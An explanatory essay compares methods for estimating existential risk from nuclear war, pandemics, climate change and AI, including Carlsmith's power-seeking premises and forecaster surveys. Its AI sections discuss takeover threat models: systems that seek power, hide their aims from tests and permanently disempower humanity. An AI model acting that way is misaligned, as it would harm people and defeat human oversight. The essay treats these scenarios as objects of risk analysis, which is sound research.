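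Astronomers can calculate how many close passes to expect for every impact, but nobody knows how many nuclear crises to expect for every nuclear war, so estimates of nuclear risk rely more on judgement. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who also studies nuclear risk, multiplied the probabilities of four successive events that could turn a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis into a nuclear war. Beard and colleagues note that Hellman openly chose evidence that would not make the result look alarmist.

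A cruder calculation shows how much such chains depend on opinion. If we count the Cuban missile crisis as the only one of its kind in 81 years, the annual chance of another is about 1.2%. Multiplying this by Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war, between one in three and even, gives an annual risk of 0.4–0.6%. This result is based on a single event and Kennedy's impression of how likely it was to lead to war.

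In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a group of forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which they considered similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. They thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause.

Forecasters can disagree enormously on more specific questions. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that their answers ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a factor of four million. Such a death would require several steps, including a wider war, a decision to use nuclear weapons and the choice of London as a target. If one person's probability is ten times higher than another's at each of six steps, their final estimates will differ by a factor of a million.

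### The 2024 survey of nuclear specialists

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey of specialists on nuclear risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network carried out. The specialists estimated the chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

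| Group | Number of people | Median | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

The specialists' median implies an annual risk of about 0.25%, and the superforecasters' about 0.05%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' answers implied an annual risk of 0.05–0.06% for a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. That is at least as high as the superforecasters' estimate here, although the death toll is about 80 times as large. Different people took part, and some may have changed their minds, but superforecasters probably also pay too little attention to how many deaths a question specifies when they estimate the risk of nuclear war.

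Specialists who gave high probabilities cited conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low probabilities cited deterrence and the long period without nuclear use. Some also argued that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at cities. The whole group considered a war between Russia and NATO the most likely cause, but gave substantial probabilities to war between every other pair of rivals in the survey, such as India and Pakistan.

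Williams and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if various events happened before 2030. The table shows the specialists' medians.

| Event before 2030 | Probability | Change in the risk of a nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A state deliberately uses a nuclear weapon, knowing the facts | 1% | 4 times |
| A state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 3 times |
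| A weapon explodes by accident | 1% | No change |
| Fighting between Russia and the United States kills over 500 people | 5% | 3.1 times |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 times |

Multiplying the 5% median by four gives 20%, so a typical specialist would probably still expect humanity to avoid a catastrophe after a deliberate nuclear attack. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after an accidental explosion, because it might frighten governments into making their weapons safer.

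These answers are more detailed than a single probability, but they are still opinions. A third of the respondents gave at least one inconsistent set of answers, for example by expecting a higher risk both if an event happened and if it did not.

There is little evidence on how accurately specialists forecast nuclear war. In a 2005 survey, 79 specialists in security and the spread of nuclear weapons gave a median probability of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this is only weak evidence against their accuracy, because their median estimate implied an 80% chance of that outcome.

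### From nuclear war to extinction

A war that kills 10 million people is still very far from extinction. The main argument for a much higher death toll is nuclear winter. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Governments decide how many weapons to use, and on which targets.
2. The explosions start fires, which may merge into firestorms.
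3. The fires produce soot, and the hottest ones may lift it into the stratosphere.
4. The soot blocks sunlight and damages the ozone layer, so the land cools and more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground.
5. Harvests fail, and people adapt or starve.

Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years.

Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce and how far the soot would spread. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill two billion people and, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion. Reisner and colleagues predicted in 2019 that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects.

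The National Academies' review did not settle the dispute. Its committee examined existing research without running new models, and its remit did not cover radioactive fallout. It found that the fires and their smoke are among the least certain parts of the chain. Past city fires may be a poor guide because builders now use different materials, and researchers know little about how rubble burns. Uncertainty grows with every step, and the effects on ecosystems and society are also among the most uncertain, partly because they depend on human decisions.

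The committee also criticised some assumptions that make the effects look worse. Many earlier studies assumed a war with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has, and some assumed that countries would fire their whole arsenals, although they would more likely fire about half. The committee proposed that future research use scenarios ranging from one explosion to 2,000 warheads. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), published a few months after the review, still described scientists as divided.

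Even under the higher estimates, many people would survive. If five billion people died, about three billion would remain, and 99.9998% of them would have to die before the population fell below 5,000. The number of people who starved would depend on how survivors responded. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on foods that could replace failed crops, and recommends field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions because more evidence is needed. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would cause extinction directly, but thinks it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

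The probability that a nuclear war would cause extinction can't be estimated from the record of past wars, so it is a judgement, and it largely determines the final estimate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction. With the annual risk of war from the Cuban example, 0.4–0.6%, this gives an extinction risk of 0.04–0.06% per century, close to the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.074% by 2100. If 1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk would be 0.4–0.6% per century.

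### Extrapolating from past epidemics

Historians have recorded many large epidemics, so estimates for natural pandemics can start from counts of past outbreaks. According to Williams, the tournament's teams did this for a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, and put the base rate between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, most often at 0.3–0.35%. If that rate continued, the chance of such a disease by 2100 would be about 20–24%. The teams disagreed about how many centuries to include and how far to trust old death tolls.

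Most forecasters then lowered this figure. They argued that vaccines, antibiotics and better general health have made pandemics less deadly. Many of the worst past epidemics also struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas. Now that people and their diseases travel everywhere, an epidemic on that scale would probably need a new pathogen. But travel also spreads disease faster, and ageing populations are more vulnerable. Forecasters have to judge how much each of these changes should move the historical figure.

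Forecasters have far fewer past cases to count for deliberately released or engineered pathogens. Most teams counted only successful attacks, and for most questions about biological weapons they found none. The main exception was attacks by states that killed at least 1,000 people, such as Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Many forecasters doubted that a state would want a weapon it could not aim, though some thought that states without nuclear weapons might want biological weapons as a deterrent.

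People who want a number for extinction from engineered pathogens have three main starting points: past attacks, laboratory accidents and expert opinion.

**Past attacks.** Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), discussed by Beard and colleagues, assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, so attacks become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Researchers can estimate that factor from small attacks and extend the pattern to very large ones.

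The result depends heavily on how quickly attacks become rarer as death tolls rise, as an invented example shows. Going from 100 deaths to 8 billion takes almost eight tenfold increases. If attacks become half as frequent with each increase, about 1 in 240 attacks that kill at least 100 people would kill everyone, compared with about 1 in 330,000 if they become five times rarer. Past attacks are too few and too small to show how quickly the frequency falls, and the pattern may not continue that far. A pathogen that kills thousands in one city may be biologically incapable of reaching everyone on Earth.

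The choice of curve also affects the estimate. Another researcher assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, which makes very large events much rarer than a power law does. If one outbreak in ten kills more than a million people, only one in 10 billion would kill more than 10 million under an exponential distribution. Under a power law in which outbreaks become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, one in 30 would.

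To estimate the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory accident, researchers multiply the chance that a worker catches a modified virus by the chance that the infection escapes and starts a pandemic. Beard and colleagues report that two groups used the same simple model to assess research on modified influenza viruses, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. One source of disagreement is how far to rely on old accident records, since safety standards have improved. To estimate the risk of extinction, researchers must also estimate what fraction of such pandemics would cause it.

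**Expert opinion.** Surveys such as the one in Oxford in 2008, which produced an estimate of 2% for an engineered pandemic, collect final probabilities without the intermediate steps. Respondents may have used either of the other methods, or neither.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low" but did not rule it out. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from the same cause at 1 in 30 this century. Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, but the difference between the estimates mostly reflects different judgements about technology that does not exist yet.

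ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic could kill or sterilise nearly everyone, including isolated groups. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

Engineered pathogens might avoid some of the limits on natural ones. A pathogen that caused no symptoms for a long time could infect most of humanity before anyone noticed it. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. The group feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators. These possibilities are good reasons not to treat the record of natural disease as a limit on engineered pathogens, but they don't show whether anyone will build such a pathogen or whether it would reach every survivor.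 A pandemic may also be more dangerous in combination with other disasters, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction is most plausible in that case.

### Extreme warming and what might follow

Climate scientists can measure emissions and temperatures, and they have detailed models of how one affects the other. They estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5–4°C of warming. The probability of much greater warming depends on the shape of the probability curve, which this range doesn't specify.

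Suppose the likely range has a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. An ordinary bell curve and a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, both fit the published range. The chance of more than 6°C is about 0.02% with the bell curve and about 0.4%, or 20 times as high, with the lognormal curve. Beard and colleagues point out that most climate models were not designed to assess catastrophic risks, so researchers disagree about whether to take extreme results seriously or dismiss them as failures of the model.

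Some possible mechanisms could cause warming outside the usual range. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, adding 8°C of warming. The modellers stressed that this was very uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a rough suggestion from 2009 of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for humans. Now that expected emissions are lower and the likely range is narrower, 1% looks too high.

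People live in almost every environment on Earth, so to cause extinction directly, warming would have to make all of them uninhabitable or destroy every group's ability to feed itself. Warming would also happen over decades, which gives people time to move and adapt. For reasons like these, Ord and MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Their conclusion is still a judgement. Beard and colleagues point out that a study by John Halstead, whose research MacAskill used, presents a great deal of evidence about climate change but has no specific method for turning that evidence into a probability.

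Luke Kemp and colleagues replied in 2022 that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored". If few researchers have looked for a way extreme warming could cause extinction, the failure to find one is weaker evidence that none exists. This is a good reason to be less certain about a very low estimate, but it doesn't show how much higher the estimate should be.

Kemp and colleagues also argue that climate change could make other threats worse. For example, failed harvests and mass migration might increase the risk of war, and a society under that strain would be less able to contain a pandemic. Estimates of the direct risk leave these effects out. Including them would require estimating how much warming raises the chance of a nuclear war or a pandemic, and how likely each of those is to cause extinction. These are also the least certain steps in the estimates for nuclear war and pandemics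 themselves.

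## How AI estimates are built from arguments

AI has never taken over the world, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases. Some state a probability directly. Others divide the path to catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities, as Fodor and Shah did in response to Ord. Joe Carlsmith made a much more detailed calculation of this kind at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

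### Six premises that multiply to 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

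| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
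| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't explain in his report. On the second premise, he allows that collections of narrow tools might do most jobs without any planning.

The third premise could fail if training that penalises attempts to gain power works well enough, or if tests reveal the problems in time. But a system might hide its aims, and a careless company might release one it knew was risky. On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expected smaller failures to serve as warnings but doubted that every developer would respond to them. A disaster that caused a trillion dollars of damage could still leave people in control, since that is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

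The result depends heavily on the third and fifth premises. The next table varies only those two.

| | Premise 5 at 10% | Premise 5 at 40% | Premise 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise 3 at 10%** | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| **Premise 3 at 40%** | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| **Premise 3 at 80%** | 2.6% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

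In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Faster AI progress alone probably can't explain the increase, because the product would reach only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain. Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or about scenarios that the premises don't cover. The original report suggests adding a percentage point or two for other ways AI might seize power. It leaves out catastrophes that people cause with obedient AI systems, so the 5% doesn't cover all existential risk from AI.

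Twelve reviewers gave their own overall estimates, from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest is almost four million times the lowest, and the median is just under 3%.

### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment Inc. asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of the same premises. They first answered alone, then debated on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) reports the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

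| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Direct overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives 10.4%, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what follows a trillion-dollar disaster. Carlsmith gave such a disaster a 38% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply 2%.

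The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar division when it studied people who disagreed about AI. The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds tended to be about alignment, while those most likely to change the sceptics' minds tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Further evidence that alignment is difficult would therefore not address many of the sceptics' doubts.

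Part of the disagreement over the last premise is ethical. Someone who thinks AI systems might create a good future without us could accept that humanity will lose power and still deny that this is a catastrophe. Replacing the superforecasters' probability for that premise with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. Their direct estimate of the probability that all six premises are true is five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, although this figure covers another 130 years. Compared with Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, AI is twice as dangerous using the product of the medians, ten times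 using the direct estimate and 24 times using the 2.4% figure.

Carlsmith lowered the estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments did not persuade Carlsmith to lower it further, their record on long-range questions was unproven, and Carlsmith had already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried.

### Does a long chain make the risk look too small?

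In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which comes to 1.6%. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks Silver probably didn't account for the connection between stages. A candidate who has survived the first four is clearly strong, and should have a much better than even chance of surviving the fifth.

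The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the three mistakes that Yudkowsky says it involves:

- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so every extra stage lowers the total.

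Harms was replying to a blogger who had estimated a 2.6% risk from misaligned AI by considering five ways humanity might escape. The blogger answered that each probability explicitly assumed the other escapes had failed. This is a fair defence against the first objection but not the second. The blogger separately gave an 8% chance to catastrophe through human misuse of AI, about three times the estimate for misaligned AI. People also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they overestimate the probability of a story with many parts because they forget that it is less likely than any one of its parts.

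Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith's number is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), Soares uses a shorter, three-premise version of the argument and gives the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. The product is 77%, which Soares suspects is still too low. Carlsmith's own probabilities for the shorter version are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is only a weak check on the original 5%, because Carlsmith chose the numbers to be consistent with it.

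The superforecasters' answers are better evidence of a problem. Their 1% and 0.2% both describe the same six premises, so overlooked routes can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from multiplying medians, because the result can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products. But medians can't explain the same pattern in one of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose probabilities for the premises multiply to 44% and whose overall estimate was 65%.

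A chain can also make the risk look too large, because it lowers the probability of whatever outcome comes at its end, and that outcome can be survival. Harms gives the example of someone who assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 37%, so the risk is 63%, even though 99% seemed a cautious guess for any single year.

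The premises may also look more likely than they are. People who know little about a subject often think it is modest to avoid tiny probabilities. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years because a lower figure would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his estimate is about 700 times too high. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise could be a mistake of this kind. Thorstad, the critic of Ord's table, gave the same premise 0.1% in a review of Carlsmith's report.

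Carlsmith shares some of this unease. The scenario seems to him like one very specific way the future could go, and most such visions turn out wrong. His friends and colleagues are also mostly people who worry about AI.

If someone keeps all six probabilities between 20% and 80%, the product will be between 0.006% and 26%. Avoiding extremes therefore rules out both Soares's answer and Thorstad's before anyone considers the evidence. Using fewer premises doesn't solve this, because it may only hide how many things have to happen. A better test is to also estimate the total directly and treat a large gap between the two results as a sign that neither is reliable.

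### Methods for AI and for other risks

Carlsmith's method multiplies a chain of probabilities, as do the calculations for laboratory accidents and nuclear crises. Unlike his, those calculations include at least some counts of past events. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, and every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion.

They sort the methods into four groups. Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument, use little or no evidence about particular hazards. Modelling extends past data or represents how a disaster would unfold. Subjective methods collect opinions from one person or many. Structured methods are designed to improve those opinions or give more weight to the better ones.

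Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the available evidence), handling of uncertainty (including correcting for bias), accessibility (whether a small research group could use the method) and utility (whether the results help people make decisions).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | Total risk |
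| Extending past data, simple models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, asteroids, space weather, physics experiments, pandemics, nuclear war |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium | None |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low | Total risk, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
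| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, total risk |
| Weighted opinions | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
| Structured discussion, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, total risk |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Total risk |

The best-rated methods for AI are therefore only in the middle of the table, while researchers on pandemics, climate and asteroids can adapt large scientific models. Two of the other methods could fix some of the problems with Carlsmith's chain. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the events that could cause a failure, can include alternative routes. A Bayesian network can also represent how one event changes the probability of others. Neither would supply the missing data, so someone would still have to guess the numbers.

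Beard and colleagues particularly recommended structured discussion for AI, where unstructured surveys were the norm. Researchers have since tried it in the 2022 tournament and MIT's Delphi study. The estimates still vary widely, so better procedures have not made up for the lack of evidence.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Baum splits the probability into two parts:

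*P*(existential catastrophe) = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and *P*₂ is the probability that the event is severe enough to become an existential catastrophe. The two need different kinds of research, because *P*₂ depends on how well survivors cope. If we treat the trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's model as the initial event, he and the superforecasters roughly agree about *P*₁ but differ by a factor of 19 over *P*₂, so better forecasts of AI accidents would not settle their dispute.

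Baum also found that the easiest methods to use generally give the worst results, and argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off between quality and ease of use, but replied that the field was doing so poorly it could easily improve both.

### The case for ignoring the AI figures

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Baum. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

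The first way to estimate a risk is to count similar events, as car insurers do. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The second way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because scientists can use thousands of smaller impacts to work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and physics to estimate the damage. There is no comparable theory of how AI systems behave. Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, but Thorstad raises five challenges to such proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

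The third is to point to a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But such events are a small part of the record, and each error barely affects the score. Telling the two forecasters apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

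Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that logarithmic scoring gives unsure forecasters a reason to err on the high side, since it imposes an infinite penalty on a forecast of zero if the event happens, but nobody could apply that penalty after extinction.

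They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to those people, and that a guess doesn't do this. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

The same objections undermine tables that compare causes, such as Ord's. But the figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics also depend on judgement for the last step to extinction. Anyone who rejects the AI figure because it lacks a reference class, a theory and a record should reject those figures too, leaving little to compare except natural hazards.

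### Can anyone do without a number?

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give a probability still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments shouldn't treat the risk as urgent, and that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Both claims depend on how likely various outcomes are, but without numbers, readers can interpret them very differently.

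Setting priorities also implies estimates of probability. Suppose a government cares only about preventing extinction and could halve either the risk from asteroids or the risk from AI for the same money. If it chooses asteroids, it is acting as if extinction from AI were less likely than extinction from asteroids, even if nobody wrote down a figure. Real choices involve other considerations, so they reveal only rough limits on what someone believes. Policies that help at any level of risk don't require an estimate, but some choices still do.

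Numbers also make it easier to spot contradictions. Hickman describes someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise that estimate to 1 in 1,000 if the attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this.

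Hickman argues that forecasts are useful even without a clear reference class, citing Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The forecast probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators still disagreed, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This success is weak evidence that people can forecast extinction by 2100, because the Ukraine question resolved within weeks and the forecasters had track records on similar questions. Hickman gives a good reason to state beliefs as numbers but doesn't show that those numbers are accurate.

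### A well-supported small number beside a poorly supported large one

One way to compare such figures is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, a starting probability chosen before looking at the particular argument. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves. If we measure everything in powers of ten, the standard formula is

adjusted value = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior, where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

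Here *s* is how far risks typically lie from the prior, and *e* is the typical error in the estimate. Ord estimates the risk at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. If *s* is one power of ten, and *e* is two powers of ten for AI and half a power for nuclear war, then *w* is 0.2 for AI and 0.8 for nuclear war.

| Prior | AI, adjusted | Nuclear war, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
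| 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.04% |

AI ranks first with either of the higher priors and second with the lowest. Shrinking the estimate toward a prior therefore shifts the dispute to which prior to use, which is just as hard to settle because there is a lack of similar past events. It can also adjust for the same doubts twice, because Carlsmith had already tried to allow for general doubts about such arguments.

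These adjusted figures are middle values, but decisions should use the average of all the values a person considers possible. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally plausible should give a probability of about 5%. Averaging makes the estimates in the last row nearly equal, at about 0.05% for AI and 0.07% for nuclear war. Weak evidence is a reason to expect an estimate to change, but it does not by itself justify treating the risk as small.

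Reporting a range shows how uncertain an estimate is. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses wide ranges for the uncertain steps in an argument about AI, and finds that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, with a best estimate of 1.6%. But a range may reflect only one person's uncertainty. Carlsmith's 1–40% for AI lies entirely above the 0.03–0.3% that Ord's margin of error allows for nuclear war. If we extend the AI range down to the superforecasters' product of 0.2%, the two ranges overlap.

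Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are in that estimate. A table could then list AI at 10% with low confidence and asteroids at one in a million with high confidence.

The most cautious approach is to rank causes only where their estimates differ by more than the likely error. If Ord's 10% for AI could be a hundred times too high, the lowest plausible value is 0.1%. That equals his figures for nuclear war and climate change but is still ten times his figure for all natural hazards. Ten of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers put the risk from AI by 2070 above Ord's figures for both nuclear war and natural hazards over a century, but the other two put it below both, which contradicts even this limited ranking.

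## Why AI is usually ranked first, and the case against

Carlsmith's premises lead to a probability for AI alone. Ranking AI above other causes takes an argument that compares them, and the usual reasons fit into five premises:

1. Most other catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild.
2. A capable AI system whose goals conflict with ours could act against the survivors and stop them from recovering.
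3. Humanity's long survival puts no limit on the danger from a new technology.
4. People will probably build such AI this century.
5. Nobody can be sure of aligning it with human values.

The first premise supports ranking nuclear war and climate change below AI. The third explains why the low estimate for natural hazards doesn't carry over to AI. Engineered pathogens are harder to rank, because they are also new and someone might design one to leave few survivors. The second premise distinguishes AI from them, since a pathogen can't plan a response when people hide from it. Even if all five premises are true, they don't imply any particular probability.

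### Survivors, and what an AI could do about them

The first premise is well supported when it comes to extinction, since about three billion people survive even in the worst estimates of nuclear winter. One XPT team wrote that humanity would survive the most extreme biological weapon if a single tribe cut itself off completely.

The best objection is that survivors might never rebuild civilisation. A single tribe might live on for thousands of years without doing so, and no society has ever had to recover from a worldwide collapse. Most catastrophes would leave far more people than a single tribe, along with tools, books and farmland. Still, the premise that some people would survive other catastrophes is a better reason to rank AI first for extinction than for existential catastrophe.

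An AI trying to kill everyone would also struggle to reach remote communities, which was perhaps the most common argument in the XPT against extinction from AI. One team reasoned that a hostile AI would not exterminate the world's raccoons, because they pose little or no threat to it, and that it would have no more reason to track down people living in remote parts of Papua New Guinea. Another team expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to attack a hostile AI while it was still trying to gain control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories.

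The raccoon comparison is a good reason to lower the probability of extinction, but anyone who makes it accepts much of the second premise. Raccoons survive but have no say in whether people cut down their forest, and humans permanently in that position would be disempowered. The military objection is stronger, because an attack on the AI could prevent a takeover as well as extinction, but only if people recognised the danger while the AI was still weak. A third team expected people to hand over more and more responsibility to AI because it is efficient and convenient, so there might be no obvious moment to attack.

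### What the past can tell us about a new technology

Humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes throughout its history, so its survival limits how high the risk from them can be. That argument doesn't apply to advanced AI, which is new. Sceptics can instead point to patterns in the history of technology, and anyone who expects AI to break them has to explain why. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2023 study of disagreement about AI listed some of these patterns: nobody has built a technology that could wipe out humanity (assuming that nuclear war and engineered pandemics would leave survivors), no technology that could kill more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has been automated from end to end.

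The weight these patterns deserve depends on what we compare AI with. If we apply Laplace's rule, 1/(*n* + 2), and count 1,000 past inventions as the *n* trials, the chance that the next one destroys humanity is about 0.1%. If only ten were powerful enough to count, the chance is about 8%. If nothing like superhuman AI has existed before, *n* is zero and the chance is 50%. We can't tell from history which count is right. The third premise therefore removes one reason for a low estimate but doesn't support a high one.

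### How soon such AI might arrive

XPT participants who doubted the fourth premise argued that experts and enthusiasts had been far too optimistic about AI, citing bold predictions, such as Ray Kurzweil's, that had not come true. Some participants thought deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, was a dead end. Since 2022, however, forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it.

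METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

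The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year.

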